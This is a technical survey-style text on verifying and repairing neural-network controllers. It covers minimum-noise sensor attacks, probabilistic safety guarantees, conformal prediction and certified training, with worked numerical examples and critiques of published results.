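*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the MDP attack ATLA and groups it with attacks that need no access to the controller's gradients. The attack came within 0.05 percentage points of the minimum, but a tester could know this only by computing the minimum. A tester who had only the other two attacks might have concluded that the controller tolerates 13 per cent noise, about eight times the true limit for these runs.

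The comparison is somewhat unfair to those two attacks, which were designed to corrupt few readings rather than to keep each error small. Those attacks needed about eight corrupted readings per run. The MDP attack can corrupt all 15, though some of the minimum-noise runs needed only six.

### An earlier tree search in CROP

Krish and colleagues call their method the first guaranteed to find the smallest noise that makes a system fail. CROP, the set of reward certificates by Wu and colleagues, had already used a similar search tree. CROP's search starts with zero noise, follows every run possible at that level, and records the lowest total reward. A queue holds the noise levels at which further actions become possible. The search raises the noise to the next level in the queue, follows the new runs, and updates the lowest reward.

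The result is a list of noise levels with a guaranteed reward for each. In CartPole, the reward counts the steps before the pole falls. Noise that can topple the pole must therefore be at least as large as the level at which the guaranteed reward first drops below its maximum.

CROP certifies a smoothed controller rather than the original network, and it measures errors by their Euclidean length. For each action, it uses samples to compute a lower bound on the error needed to trigger that action, so the tree may contain actions that no error of that size can trigger. The guaranteed reward is then lower than necessary.

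Each of these estimates also has a probability α of being wrong. If the explored runs contain N states where an attack could change the action, the certificate holds with probability (1 − α)ᴺ. The experiments used α = 0.05, so with 20 such states the probability is only 36 per cent. Reducing α to 0.0026 raises it to 95 per cent and widens the margin for sampling error by only about 40 per cent.

Sampling has the advantage of working for networks with image inputs. Wu and colleagues followed runs of 200 steps in two Atari games. If rewards are never negative, their search can abandon a run as soon as its reward reaches the lowest total found so far. In the worst case, the search's computing time still grows exponentially, and they advise against using it with many actions or long runs.

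### From one starting state to many

Each minimum-noise search covers a single state. Krish and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to look for the worst state in a set, with the minimum noise in place of the robustness value. On ACAS Xu, Bayesian optimisation took about 110 searches to get close to the lowest known value, while random sampling took more than 200.

The guarantee does not extend to the set of states. Bayesian optimisation found a collision state that needs 0.65 per cent noise, but a uniform grid contained one that needs only 0.63 per cent. The optimiser's statistical model assumes that neighbouring states have similar minima, but the minima jump near the 0.63 per cent state. Such jumps are natural with discrete actions, because a tiny shift in the state can change the network's choice of action and therefore the rest of the run.

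The lowest value on the grid is 0.63 per cent, but less noise may cause a collision from a state between the grid points. The paper's remark that no smaller amount of noise leads to a collision is therefore too strong.

The figure also applies only to the two aircraft speeds that Krish and colleagues chose. Bak and Tran found collisions with perfect sensors when they analysed ACAS Xu networks over the whole range of speeds, so the smallest noise that causes a collision over that range is zero. Many of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the system with rounded states was safe. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a real collision, with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second.

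Krish and colleagues' search for the smallest noise that causes a failure needs only a simulator, but they suggest that reachability analysis might find this minimum for a whole set of starting states if the plant's equations are available. The backward sets that Akinwande and colleagues compute would be a natural starting point, because they contain the states from which a particular network may reach a target. Some earlier definitions of backward sets covered every action the plant permits, which would make the result far too pessimistic about a specific controller.

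### Continuous actions

If a network can output any steering angle, the tree has infinitely many branches. The same is true of a controller that filters its sensor readings, even if it has a finite list of actions, because an error changes the filter's memory as well as the action. The method also fails with random gusts, since one action can then lead to many next states.

Dubins Rejoin originally had continuous controls. Krish and colleagues trained a controller on a version with four rudder and four throttle settings, which gives the 16 actions in the table. They fed the errors from its failing runs to the original continuous controller. The aircraft came close to the 150-foot limit but never crossed it, probably because the coarse settings had produced a rather different controller. Errors chosen for the continuous controller might still cause a collision, so the test does not show that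 it tolerates 7.2 per cent noise.

The search seems to have no direct extension to continuous actions. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) trained continuous controllers that could be verified with input errors up to nine times as large as standard training allowed. Such a proof gives an error that the controller tolerates, but not the smallest error that makes it fail.

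*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for the smallest change that causes a failure and works with continuous actions. An outer search proposes a change to the system's parameters, such as how strongly a car responds to steering. An inner search then looks for a run that violates the specification under that change. Both searches rely on simulation, so they may miss a smaller harmful change.

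Their changes also stay fixed during a run, while sensor errors can vary from step to step. The controller with K = 1.5 from the previous section shows how much this matters. With sensor error e, its loop is

x(t+1) = −0.3x(t) − 1.5e(t).

When the system starts from x = 0, a constant error causes a failure only if it is larger than 0.67. Errors that change sign at every step reinforce one another and cause a failure at any size above 0.47. A search over only constant errors would therefore overestimate the tolerance by more than 40 per cent.

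*BernBRS* (2026) analyses five simulated falls backwards, for whole ranges of sensor errors at the starting step, but assumes that all later readings are correct. This kind of analysis would have missed every failure that Krish and colleagues found, because each needed errors at more than one step.

### Longer runs

With |A| actions and T steps, the tree can have |A|ᵀ nodes on its last level. For CartPole, with two actions and 15 steps, that is 32,768 nodes. For Dubins Rejoin, 15 steps would give about 10¹⁸. The search usually visits far fewer nodes, because it never follows an edge whose error is larger than the final answer. Krish and colleagues acknowledge that the search works only if the number of remaining runs is manageable. They limited CartPole to 15 steps, which is 0.3 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. For Lunar Lander, the paper gives the limit as 15 steps in one place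 and 30 in another.

A longer run may fail with less noise, so the smallest noise that causes a failure within a limited number of steps is only an upper limit on what the system tolerates indefinitely. In the small tree, this minimum is 0.59 for four or five steps but drops to 0.46 for six. The error-free run reaches 0.46 after five steps, and one wrong push from there moves the state to 1.05.

An invariant set gives a lower bound on the smallest noise that can cause a failure. If no error exceeds 0.416, a wrong push can happen only when |x| is at most 0.416, and the new |x| is then at most 1.2 × 0.416 + 0.5, which is just below 1. A correct push from anywhere in [−1, 1] leaves |x| at most 0.7. The state therefore never leaves [−1, 1], and the two-action controller stays safe forever with errors up to 0.416. When the system starts at 0.7, the smallest noise that can ever cause a failure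 is between 0.416 and 0.46.

In the original example with continuous actions, x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) − e(t), a short calculation gives the exact minimum for every run length. Starting from x = 0, the most harmful sequence is a constant error of size D, which moves the state after T steps to

D(1 + 0.2 + … + 0.2ᵀ⁻¹) = D(1 − 0.2ᵀ)/0.8.

The smallest noise that can push the state to the edge of the safe set within T steps is 0.8/(1 − 0.2ᵀ). This is 1 for one step, 0.833 for two and 0.806 for three. As T grows, it approaches 0.8, the limit from the invariant set. A search limited to three steps would therefore overestimate the noise this system can tolerate indefinitely by less than 1 per cent. A system that corrects errors more slowly would need much longer runs to get that close, because old errors would keep adding up for longer.

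### Closing in on the limit from both sides

When the tree search does not apply, an engineer can still find lower and upper limits on the smallest harmful noise. Each safety proof at a fixed noise bound gives a lower limit, and each successful attack gives an upper limit. The proofs can come from reachability analysis, which covers a whole set of starting states at once, or from methods that prove safety for unlimited time. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) gives such an unlimited-time proof at a given bound by treating the errors as an opponent's moves in a game. It then uses the bound to decide how coarsely the network's arithmetic can be rounded in an efficient implementation.

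The continuous example again runs for three steps from x = 0. If |x| is at most h, linear relaxation with slope 0.5 bounds the size of the next state by 0.7h + 1.5D. The bounds after one, two and three steps are 1.5D, 2.55D and 3.285D, so the proof succeeds for D up to 0.304 and fails above that. An attack with a constant error succeeds when D is just above 0.806. For D between 0.304 and 0.806, the engineer doesn't know whether the system is safe.

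Only a better proof can narrow this gap, because the attacks have already found the true minimum, 0.806. Splitting the range of each reading at zero again makes the bounds exact, so the proof succeeds up to 0.806.

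## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The proofs so far work only when the errors have a maximum size, and some errors don't. Suppose the sensor error e(t) in x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) − e(t) follows a normal distribution with variance 0.001, so its standard deviation is about 0.032. Nearly all errors are tiny, but any size is possible, including one that pushes the state past 1. A worst-case verifier would correctly classify this system as unsafe, although the chance of failure at any one step is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

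Worst-case proof also fails when the network is too large, or when the plant is available only as a simulator, which leaves no equations to bound. In all these cases it may still be possible to prove a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

The chance that a run fails is easy to confuse with the confidence in an estimate of that chance. If the noise follows a known distribution, each run has a definite chance of failing, and a proof can bound it. Confidence applies when engineers estimate from samples. "At most one run in a thousand fails, with 99 per cent confidence" means that if they repeated the whole test many times, they would reach a false conclusion at most 1 per cent of the time. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that guarantees from sampled runs contain both numbers, and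 that more data raises the confidence.

### Barrier functions for random noise

An ordinary barrier function has to satisfy its conditions for every possible next state. A stochastic barrier function B only has to do so on average. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use these conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state;
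- B(x) ≤ η for every starting state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state;
- from every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β.

The system then stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN).

The bound holds because the quantity B(x(t)) + β(N − t), tracked until the run ends or becomes unsafe, is a supermartingale, which means it never grows on average. B grows by at most β per step on average, while the other term shrinks by β. The sum starts at η + βN or less, never becomes negative, and is at least 1 if the run becomes unsafe. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is no larger than its starting value, so the chance that the run becomes unsafe is at most η + βN. Similarly, a gambler who starts with 6 cents and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 6 per cent chance of ever holding a dollar.

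With η = 0.01, β = 0.001 and N = 50, the bound is 1 − (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.94. The one-number example has these values of η and β when B = x² and the starting state satisfies |x| ≤ 0.1, because B starts at 0.01 or less and its expected next value is 0.04x² + 0.001.

The bound allows a 6 per cent chance of failure, but the true chance is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Choosing B = x⁴ gives a much tighter bound. η is then 0.0001 and β is about 0.000003, so the probability of safety over the same 50 steps is at least 0.99975. Both bounds weaken with every step, and the bound from x² reaches zero after 990 steps. No barrier can give a useful bound for unlimited time here, because normally distributed errors will eventually cause a failure with probability 1.

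Mazouz and colleagues search for B among sum-of-squares polynomials, using linear relaxation to bound the network in each region. Their network represents the plant and the controller together, and they assume normal noise with a known covariance, so the guarantee applies to the learned model under that noise. If engineers estimate the noise distribution from data, the bound also needs a confidence level. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses this case.

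### Probabilistic model checking of collision avoidance

In a yes-or-no analysis, a collision avoidance system counts as unsafe if any permitted sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each acceleration a probability. In its model of VerticalCAS, a pilot who has an advisory accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time, and the chance of doing so for forty seconds in a row is about 10⁻²⁸.

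Probabilistic model checking computes the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state. Katz and colleagues adapted it to continuous states as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell.
2. Assign probability 1 to cells that contain a near mid-air collision and 0 to all others.
3. For each cell and each possible advisory, average over the possible accelerations. For each acceleration, use the worst cell that the aircraft could enter.
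4. Keep the result for the worst advisory, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Taking the worst cell and the worst advisory can only raise the computed probability, so the result is an upper bound on the true probability. In a simplified version with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first bound on the collision probability, computed with 340,000 cells, was 1, which is useless. Splitting cells where the possible next cells had very different probabilities raised the number of cells to 8.9 million and lowered the bound to 0.0305. Further splitting where the choice of advisory mattered lowered it to 0.0268.

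The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that, from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605. If both aircraft are in level flight and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the probability is below 0.0473. The highest value is for an encounter where the intruder is about 660 feet below and both aircraft are descending fast, the ownship faster than the intruder. The bound of about 6 per cent covers the worst start of an encounter, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary encounters would end in a collision.

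### Trying for a full proof first

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UniQQ, a tool that seeks a probabilistic guarantee only when a yes-or-no proof fails. It handles random sensor errors, and first trains a neural network as a barrier function that must hold for every possible error. If no candidate passes verification in time, UniQQ looks for a stochastic barrier B with β = 0, which proves that a run from x stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x). If that bound is too low, it computes bounds for a limited number of steps. It also computes upper bounds on the safety probability, which show how much the lower bounds could still improve.

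Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four small systems. For CartPole with errors of up to 0.01, no simulated run failed. UniQQ found no ordinary barrier, but it proved safety using relaxed conditions that cover two steps ahead. With errors of up to 0.03, some simulated runs failed, so UniQQ could only bound the probability of safety. Adding simulated safety rates to the training objective raised the lower bounds by 47.5 per cent on average. The plotted bounds are averages over 10,000 starting states, so the guarantee for a particular starting state may be lower.

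One formula in the paper, an "exponential" lower bound for a limited number of steps, is wrong as printed for some systems. In the one-number example with errors spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, B = x² meets the formula's conditions, and the formula gives a safety probability of at least 0.72 for any number of steps starting from x = 0. But about one step in a hundred leads out of the safe set, so fewer than half of the runs stay safe for 100 steps. The error arises because the formula bounds the chance of being unsafe at step T, which is smaller than the chance of having been unsafe at some step up to T. The linear bound, 1 − (η + βN), does not have this problem.

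### What a series of safe runs proves

Sampling requires no equations or noise model. If a fraction p of all runs fail, the chance that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.07 per cent and n = 10,000, this is just under 0.001. After 10,000 safe runs, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.07 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes 6.9 million safe runs.

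Tests on physical robots fall far short of these numbers. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Arkhangelskiy (2026) reports in *PhAIL* that researchers usually test them on fewer than 25 runs per condition and almost never give confidence intervals. Even 25 flawless runs would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11 per cent. *HAF-VLA* (2026) does give intervals, such as a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 28 per cent for the success rate of a controller that failed all ten of its runs. By the same calculation, a controller that succeeded in all ten runs could still have a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

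### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to bound the next one, without assuming a particular noise distribution. Suppose engineers record 99 runs of the one-number system and note the largest sensor error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is at least 95 per cent. For N runs and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the kth smallest recorded error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

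If the error bound is 0.6, a new run that starts in [−1, 1] is safe with probability at least 95 per cent, because that set is invariant for errors up to 0.8.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from blurred images, and a second chooses the thrust. The team measured the position errors in simulated runs, computed conformal bounds on them, and passed the bounds to a reachability tool. The resulting sets contain the whole 90-step run with 95 per cent probability.

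Each run counts as one sample in this calculation because errors at neighbouring steps are related. Bounding each of the 90 steps separately would allow a miss rate of only 0.056 per cent per step, so any finite bound would require about 1,800 runs.

The image network's accuracy varies along the track, so Geng and colleagues divided the track into regions, each with its own error bound. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of a method whose bounds vary with time. But verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because the verifier has to follow a set separately for each region it touches. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2 per cent of the time for the regional method and 94.2 per cent for the other. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples that might have been drawn, so the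 lower figure is consistent with it.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to plants without known equations. They train a network to predict the plant's motion, use conformal prediction to bound its errors, and check whether the predicted states stay safe for all errors within those bounds. They also train the controller to pass this check. In CartPole, their controller had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the controllers from five other training methods had one beyond 20.

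With the paper's settings, the formula cannot prove a safety probability above 0.83, even if all 2,000 tested starting states pass. It also assumes that the error bounds hold with 90 per cent probability from every starting state, while standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. If the bounds always failed from one starting state in ten and always held from the rest, the average would still be 90 per cent, but the assumption would be false.

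A conformal set can also leave out rare states that the system can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies the extra conditions under which a set that covers most of the probability is also close to the true reachable set.

### Risk verification

Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how bad the worst runs are instead of counting failures. They use the robustness value of each run, such as a car's smallest distance to a wall. The value-at-risk at level 95 per cent is the robustness value that 95 per cent of runs meet or exceed, with its sign reversed so that larger numbers mean more risk. The conditional value-at-risk is the average of the sign-reversed values over the remaining 5 per cent, so it also reflects how severe the failures are.

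To allow for sampling error, their bound on the value-at-risk uses a worse run than the plain sample estimate would. With 10,000 independent runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, it uses the 136th worst run instead of roughly the 500th. If that run stayed 0.3 metres from the wall, at least 95 per cent of all runs stay at least that far away. The formula is cautious enough that, with the same data and confidence, it gives no bound at the 99 per cent level.

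Cleaveland and colleagues also bound the risk when the real system differs from the simulated one. If the two never differ by more than Δ under the same random events, the real system's risk is at most Δ higher. A car that always stays within 0.2 metres of its simulated path would keep at least 0.1 of the 0.3 metres.

Finding a useful Δ is difficult. One of their methods multiplies the largest rates at which the plant and the controller can amplify a difference. For the one-number example, the method calculates that a difference can grow by a factor of 2.2 per step, as in interval arithmetic, although the real loop shrinks it to a fifth at each step. If the sensor errors in both systems are at most 0.01, the method gives Δ = 0.84 after five steps, while the true difference never exceeds 0.025. Estimating Δ from paired runs gives a tighter value but requires the same random events in both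 systems, which may be impossible to arrange between a simulator and a physical car.

### What breaks these guarantees

Probabilistic guarantees can weaken when the environment changes. In the barrier example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises β from 0.001 to 0.004 and lowers the guarantee for 50 steps from 0.94 to 0.79. For conformal guarantees, *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, coverage falls from 1 − α to no less than 1 − α − ρ. A shift of 0.03 would therefore lower a 95 per cent guarantee to 92 per cent. Applying this bound requires knowing ρ, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities has held back practical use, particularly when the data have many dimensions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and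 Hota, 2026) states that, without a correction, the safety guarantees "collapse" once the environment differs from the one in training.

Geng and colleagues call their blurred images a distribution shift because the network was trained on sharp ones, but their calibration runs had the same blur as their test runs. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can make up for a poorly trained network, but not that the guarantee still holds if conditions change after calibration.

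A new controller can cause such a change by itself. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), engineers record how other agents move around a robot and use the data to choose a safety margin. The robot then behaves differently, the other agents react, and the data no longer describe how they move. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) correct for this by bounding how much an update can change the errors.

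**Dependent samples.** Suppose the 10,000 safe runs were 100 runs on each of 100 days, and the weather alone determines whether the runs on a given day fail. The test contains only 100 independent samples, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.07 to 6.7 per cent. Proofs based on a noise model have the same weakness. In the VerticalCAS model, ten consecutive seconds of wrong responses have a probability of one in ten million because the pilot's response is drawn independently each second, but a pilot who misreads an advisory may well keep responding wrongly for several seconds.

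An attacker chooses errors rather than drawing them at random. When errors are drawn uniformly between −0.9 and 0.9, the one-number system lasts about 100 steps on average, but an attacker who chooses −0.9 twice drives it from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.08. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile choice of accelerations could probably cause a collision even when one is very unlikely under the random model.

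Geng and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to an attacker because its reachability step covers every sequence of errors within the conformal bounds, including sequences the attacker chooses. Its guarantee fails only if the attacker can produce errors larger than those bounds.

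## Training and repairing controllers so that they can be verified

Two controllers can do a job equally well and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The navigation benchmark of the 2026 ARCH competition measures this difference. A robot starts at rest near (3, 3) and has six seconds to get past a square obstacle and reach a goal region around (0, 0). The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The first comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The second comes from training that uses a whole set of states around the current one for each adjustment. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results, along with the number of pieces into which a tool split the starting set.

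| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s (640 pieces) | verified, 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 8 s |
| immrax | – | verified, 33 s (225 pieces) |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers meet the specification. The competition report does not compare the controllers' rewards, and one pair of networks can't show whether CORA's 180-fold gap is typical.

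### Why the same behaviour can be hard to prove

The one-number example shows how such a gap can arise. Its controller, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two neurons that both switch at zero. Without splitting, linear relaxation bounds the size of the next state by 0.5 at best, although the true limit is 0.2. The network u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) outputs the same actions for every x from −1 to 1. Its only neuron is on throughout that range, so linear relaxation gives the exact limit of 0.2.

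A network can also be harder to verify than the original. Suppose it has two extra neurons that both compute ReLU(x), one with output weight w and the other with −w. Their outputs cancel, so the actions stay the same. But the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, and the relaxation errors add up instead of cancelling. The best bound grows to 0.5 + 0.5w. With w = 2 it is 1.5, so the verifier can no longer prove without splitting that the state stays within 1. Ordinary training does not penalize the extra pair, because the reward depends only on the actions.

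Set-based training passes whole sets of inputs through the network, so the gradient also reflects how much the weights enlarge those sets. In experiments by Wendl and colleagues, set-based training made controllers easier to verify, while training on adversarial inputs improved them only against the attack used in training.

### The counterexample loop

A proof for unlimited time also needs a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. A common way to learn one together with the controller is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS):

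1. Start with a controller and a candidate certificate, both with adjustable weights.
2. Train both to satisfy the certificate's conditions at a set of stored states.
3. Search for states that violate the conditions, first with a cheap gradient search and then with a verifier.
4. If the verifier proves that there are none, stop. Otherwise, add the violating states to the stored ones and return to step 2.

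The plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) from the section on unlimited-time guarantees is a small example. It has no controller to train, so the loop only has to find a number c for which V = x² + cy² decreases at every step.

| Round | c | Counterexample (x, y) | V before and after the step | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1, then 4.25 | c > 5.33 |
| 2 | 6 | (1, 1) | 7, then 7.75 | c > 7 |
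| 3 | 7.1 | (4, 3) | 79.9, then 79.975 | c > 7.11 |
| 4 | 8 | none | – | – |

The loop is not guaranteed to end. If c could not go above 7, no valid certificate of this form would exist and the verifier would keep returning counterexamples. If each round raised c only as far as the latest counterexample required, c could approach 7.11 without ever passing it. Requiring a margin at every stored state avoids this second problem.

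Neural networks add another difficulty, because a weight change that fixes a violation at one state also changes the network's output at other states and can create new violations there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate until training fails. The loop can also stall when the verifier returns "unknown", because there is then no counterexample to train on.

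### Finding a good starting point

Their two-stage method therefore trains a nearly working controller and certificate before the loop begins. The first stage uses a theorem by Zubov about a function W. W is 0 at the target, lies between 0 and 1 at every other state from which the system converges, and approaches 1 at the edge of that region. One such function adds up a power of the distance from the target over the whole run from a given state, then maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. If the run never settles, the total is infinite and W is 1 at that starting state. For the one-number example with the actuator limit, W would rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at |x| = 0.5.

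An estimate of W shows roughly where the region of attraction ends, so the program can choose training states from both sides of the edge. In the cart-pole system, the region filled less than 1 per cent of the final training box, so nearly all randomly sampled states would have been outside it. The program starts with a small box and periodically enlarges it to include the farthest states that converging runs pass through. It estimates W by simulating a short stretch of each run, as little as 0.01 seconds, and using its current estimate for the rest, because computing W exactly would mean simulating every run until it settles.

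The second stage is the counterexample loop, with a penalty that keeps W from changing much. The loop stops when the gradient search has found no violation for a set number of rounds, and α,β-CROWN then attempts the proof. The certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. But volume ratios grow quickly with the number of state variables. A set 7.3 times as wide in each of six dimensions has about 150,000 times the volume. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times as fast as with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, on the systems that could be verified.

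### Adversarial training and robust performance

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) extends this kind of training to systems with disturbances. Its certificate proves that the state never leaves a region under any permitted disturbance, and it bounds the total squared deviation in terms of the total squared disturbance. The training loss penalizes violations of the certificate's conditions, both at random states and at the worst states that a gradient search finds, and rewards a larger region.

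The method was tested on an inverted pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal, with an unknown extra torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed.

| Controller and certificate | Verification method | Certified area | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| both untrained | matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s |
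| both untrained | α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 min |
| only the certificate trained | α,β-CROWN | 10.8 | 33 min |
| both trained | α,β-CROWN | 12.5 | 26 min |

"Untrained" means the initial controller and certificate, which came from a classical design method. The paper's abstract reports a region up to 78 times as large as the baseline's. Most of that factor comes from the verifier, because α,β-CROWN certified 51 times the area for the same controller and certificate. Training multiplied the area by a further 1.52.

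Training on worst-case states can enlarge the region in which the claim is true, but here it also made the claim harder to prove. Before training, α,β-CROWN certified almost all of the area in which a gradient search found no violation. Afterwards it certified an area of 12.5 out of 13.1, because the more flexible certificate is harder to bound. In a second experiment, in which the motor's torque could be wrong by up to 25 per cent, training enlarged the area from 6.0 to 8.1 but raised the verification time from 21 to 96 minutes.

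### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

Certified training addresses this by penalising loose bounds directly. Linear relaxation consists of differentiable matrix operations, so gradient descent can improve the bound. In the network with the two cancelling neurons, the bound was 0.5 + 0.5w. Gradient descent on this bound pushes w towards zero, although w has no effect on the actions.

Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN describes a way to train certificates using guaranteed bounds. The program divides the state space into boxes, computes a lower bound on the certificate's condition in each box, and penalises every bound below zero. If training fails to raise the bound in a box, the program splits the box, as in branch and bound. The loss can also include ordinary counterexamples. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model was five times as fast to verify as one trained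 with the counterexample loop.

The same idea works for reachable sets. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) add to the usual training loss a penalty that grows with the total width of the computed sets over a run. Early in training, these sets can be so large that the gradients are useless, so Shen and Chou start with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the runs. They also start with more uncertainty in the initial state than they need, and reduce it as the runs get longer.

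A bound is pessimistic, so the penalty also discourages behaviour that is safe but hard to bound. The penalty's weight determines how much this may reduce performance. Shen and Chou tested the penalty on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using 1,000 random starting sets. The computed sets were much smaller, and prediction or tracking accuracy fell only slightly.

Long runs remained difficult. For the quadrotor controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of densely sampled runs over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42 per cent of runs whose computed sets became infinite. Splitting the starting sets into eight pieces lowered that share to 24 per cent and the ratio over the longest horizon to 6.2.

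Shen and Chou also use reachable sets for planning. Their planner tries many action sequences and penalises those with large or unsafe reachable sets. Under large disturbances, it succeeded more often than an ordinary planner with an ordinary model. In a demonstration on a real robot arm, it ran at about ten plans per second. Because the planner penalises unsafe reachable sets but doesn't rule them out, it can still choose a plan that has one, so a user who needs a guarantee has to check the final plan. Any guarantee also applies to the learned model of the robot.

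### Repair after a failed proof

If a trained controller fails verification, retraining may remove the failure but cause new ones elsewhere. Blocking the last action before the failure is often too late. For example, a faulty controller for the one-number system with an actuator limit of 0.1 might do nothing when x is between 0.4 and 0.5. From 0.45, the state then moves to 0.54. Even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can from then on, the state passes 1 at step 15, so the first action is the one to change.

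ReachECO, the repair method in Kresse and colleagues' paper, searches backwards for such actions. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute reachable boxes forwards, splitting them at cell boundaries, until some box leads to an unsafe state.
2. Look for another action in that box that avoids the danger.
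3. If there is none, go back to the box one step earlier and look for an action there, followed by safe actions for all remaining steps up to the failure.
4. Record every safe continuation found, and have a constraint solver choose one action per cell that is compatible with all the records and close to the original controller.
5. Recompute the reachable boxes from the first step that the change affects, and continue.

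If two repairs in step 4 need different actions in the same cell, the search goes back further for at least one of them.

ReachECO also records states from which it has shown that no available action can prevent a failure. In the small example, these are the states with |x| above 0.5. The records let the program identify the faulty action as soon as the state reaches 0.54, instead of tracing a failure back through 15 steps. On a cruise control problem, repair and verification took 163 seconds on average without such records, 29 seconds when the program built them up during the search, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact set of these states in advance.

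On a larger version of that problem, when the methods were given the lost states, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed about 8 per cent of the controller's behaviour. Retraining the same type of controller on counterexamples until it passed took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent. When the methods were given only the collision states, ReachECO still repaired all five controllers, in 19 seconds on average. Retraining by reinforcement learning produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

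A repair may need to change only a small part of a controller, as a modified version of the navigation benchmark shows. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed the analysis. Sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare real failures or whether the computed sets were too loose there.

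### What Boolean circuits gain and lose

The controllers in these experiments are differentiable weightless controllers, which engineers train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into Boolean circuits made of small lookup tables. The circuit first rounds its inputs, which divides the input space into cells. A repair adds a memory that stores a correction for each changed cell and zero for every other cell, so the controller's output in those other cells stays the same, bit for bit.

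Verification becomes simpler because every state in a cell gets the same known action, so no tool has to bound a network's output. Unlike the counterexample loop, the repair procedure also always ends, because there are finitely many cells, actions and steps. The procedure finds a repair if one exists among the actions it searches, the computed sets are tight enough to prove that the repair works, and the constraint solver does not run out of time. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

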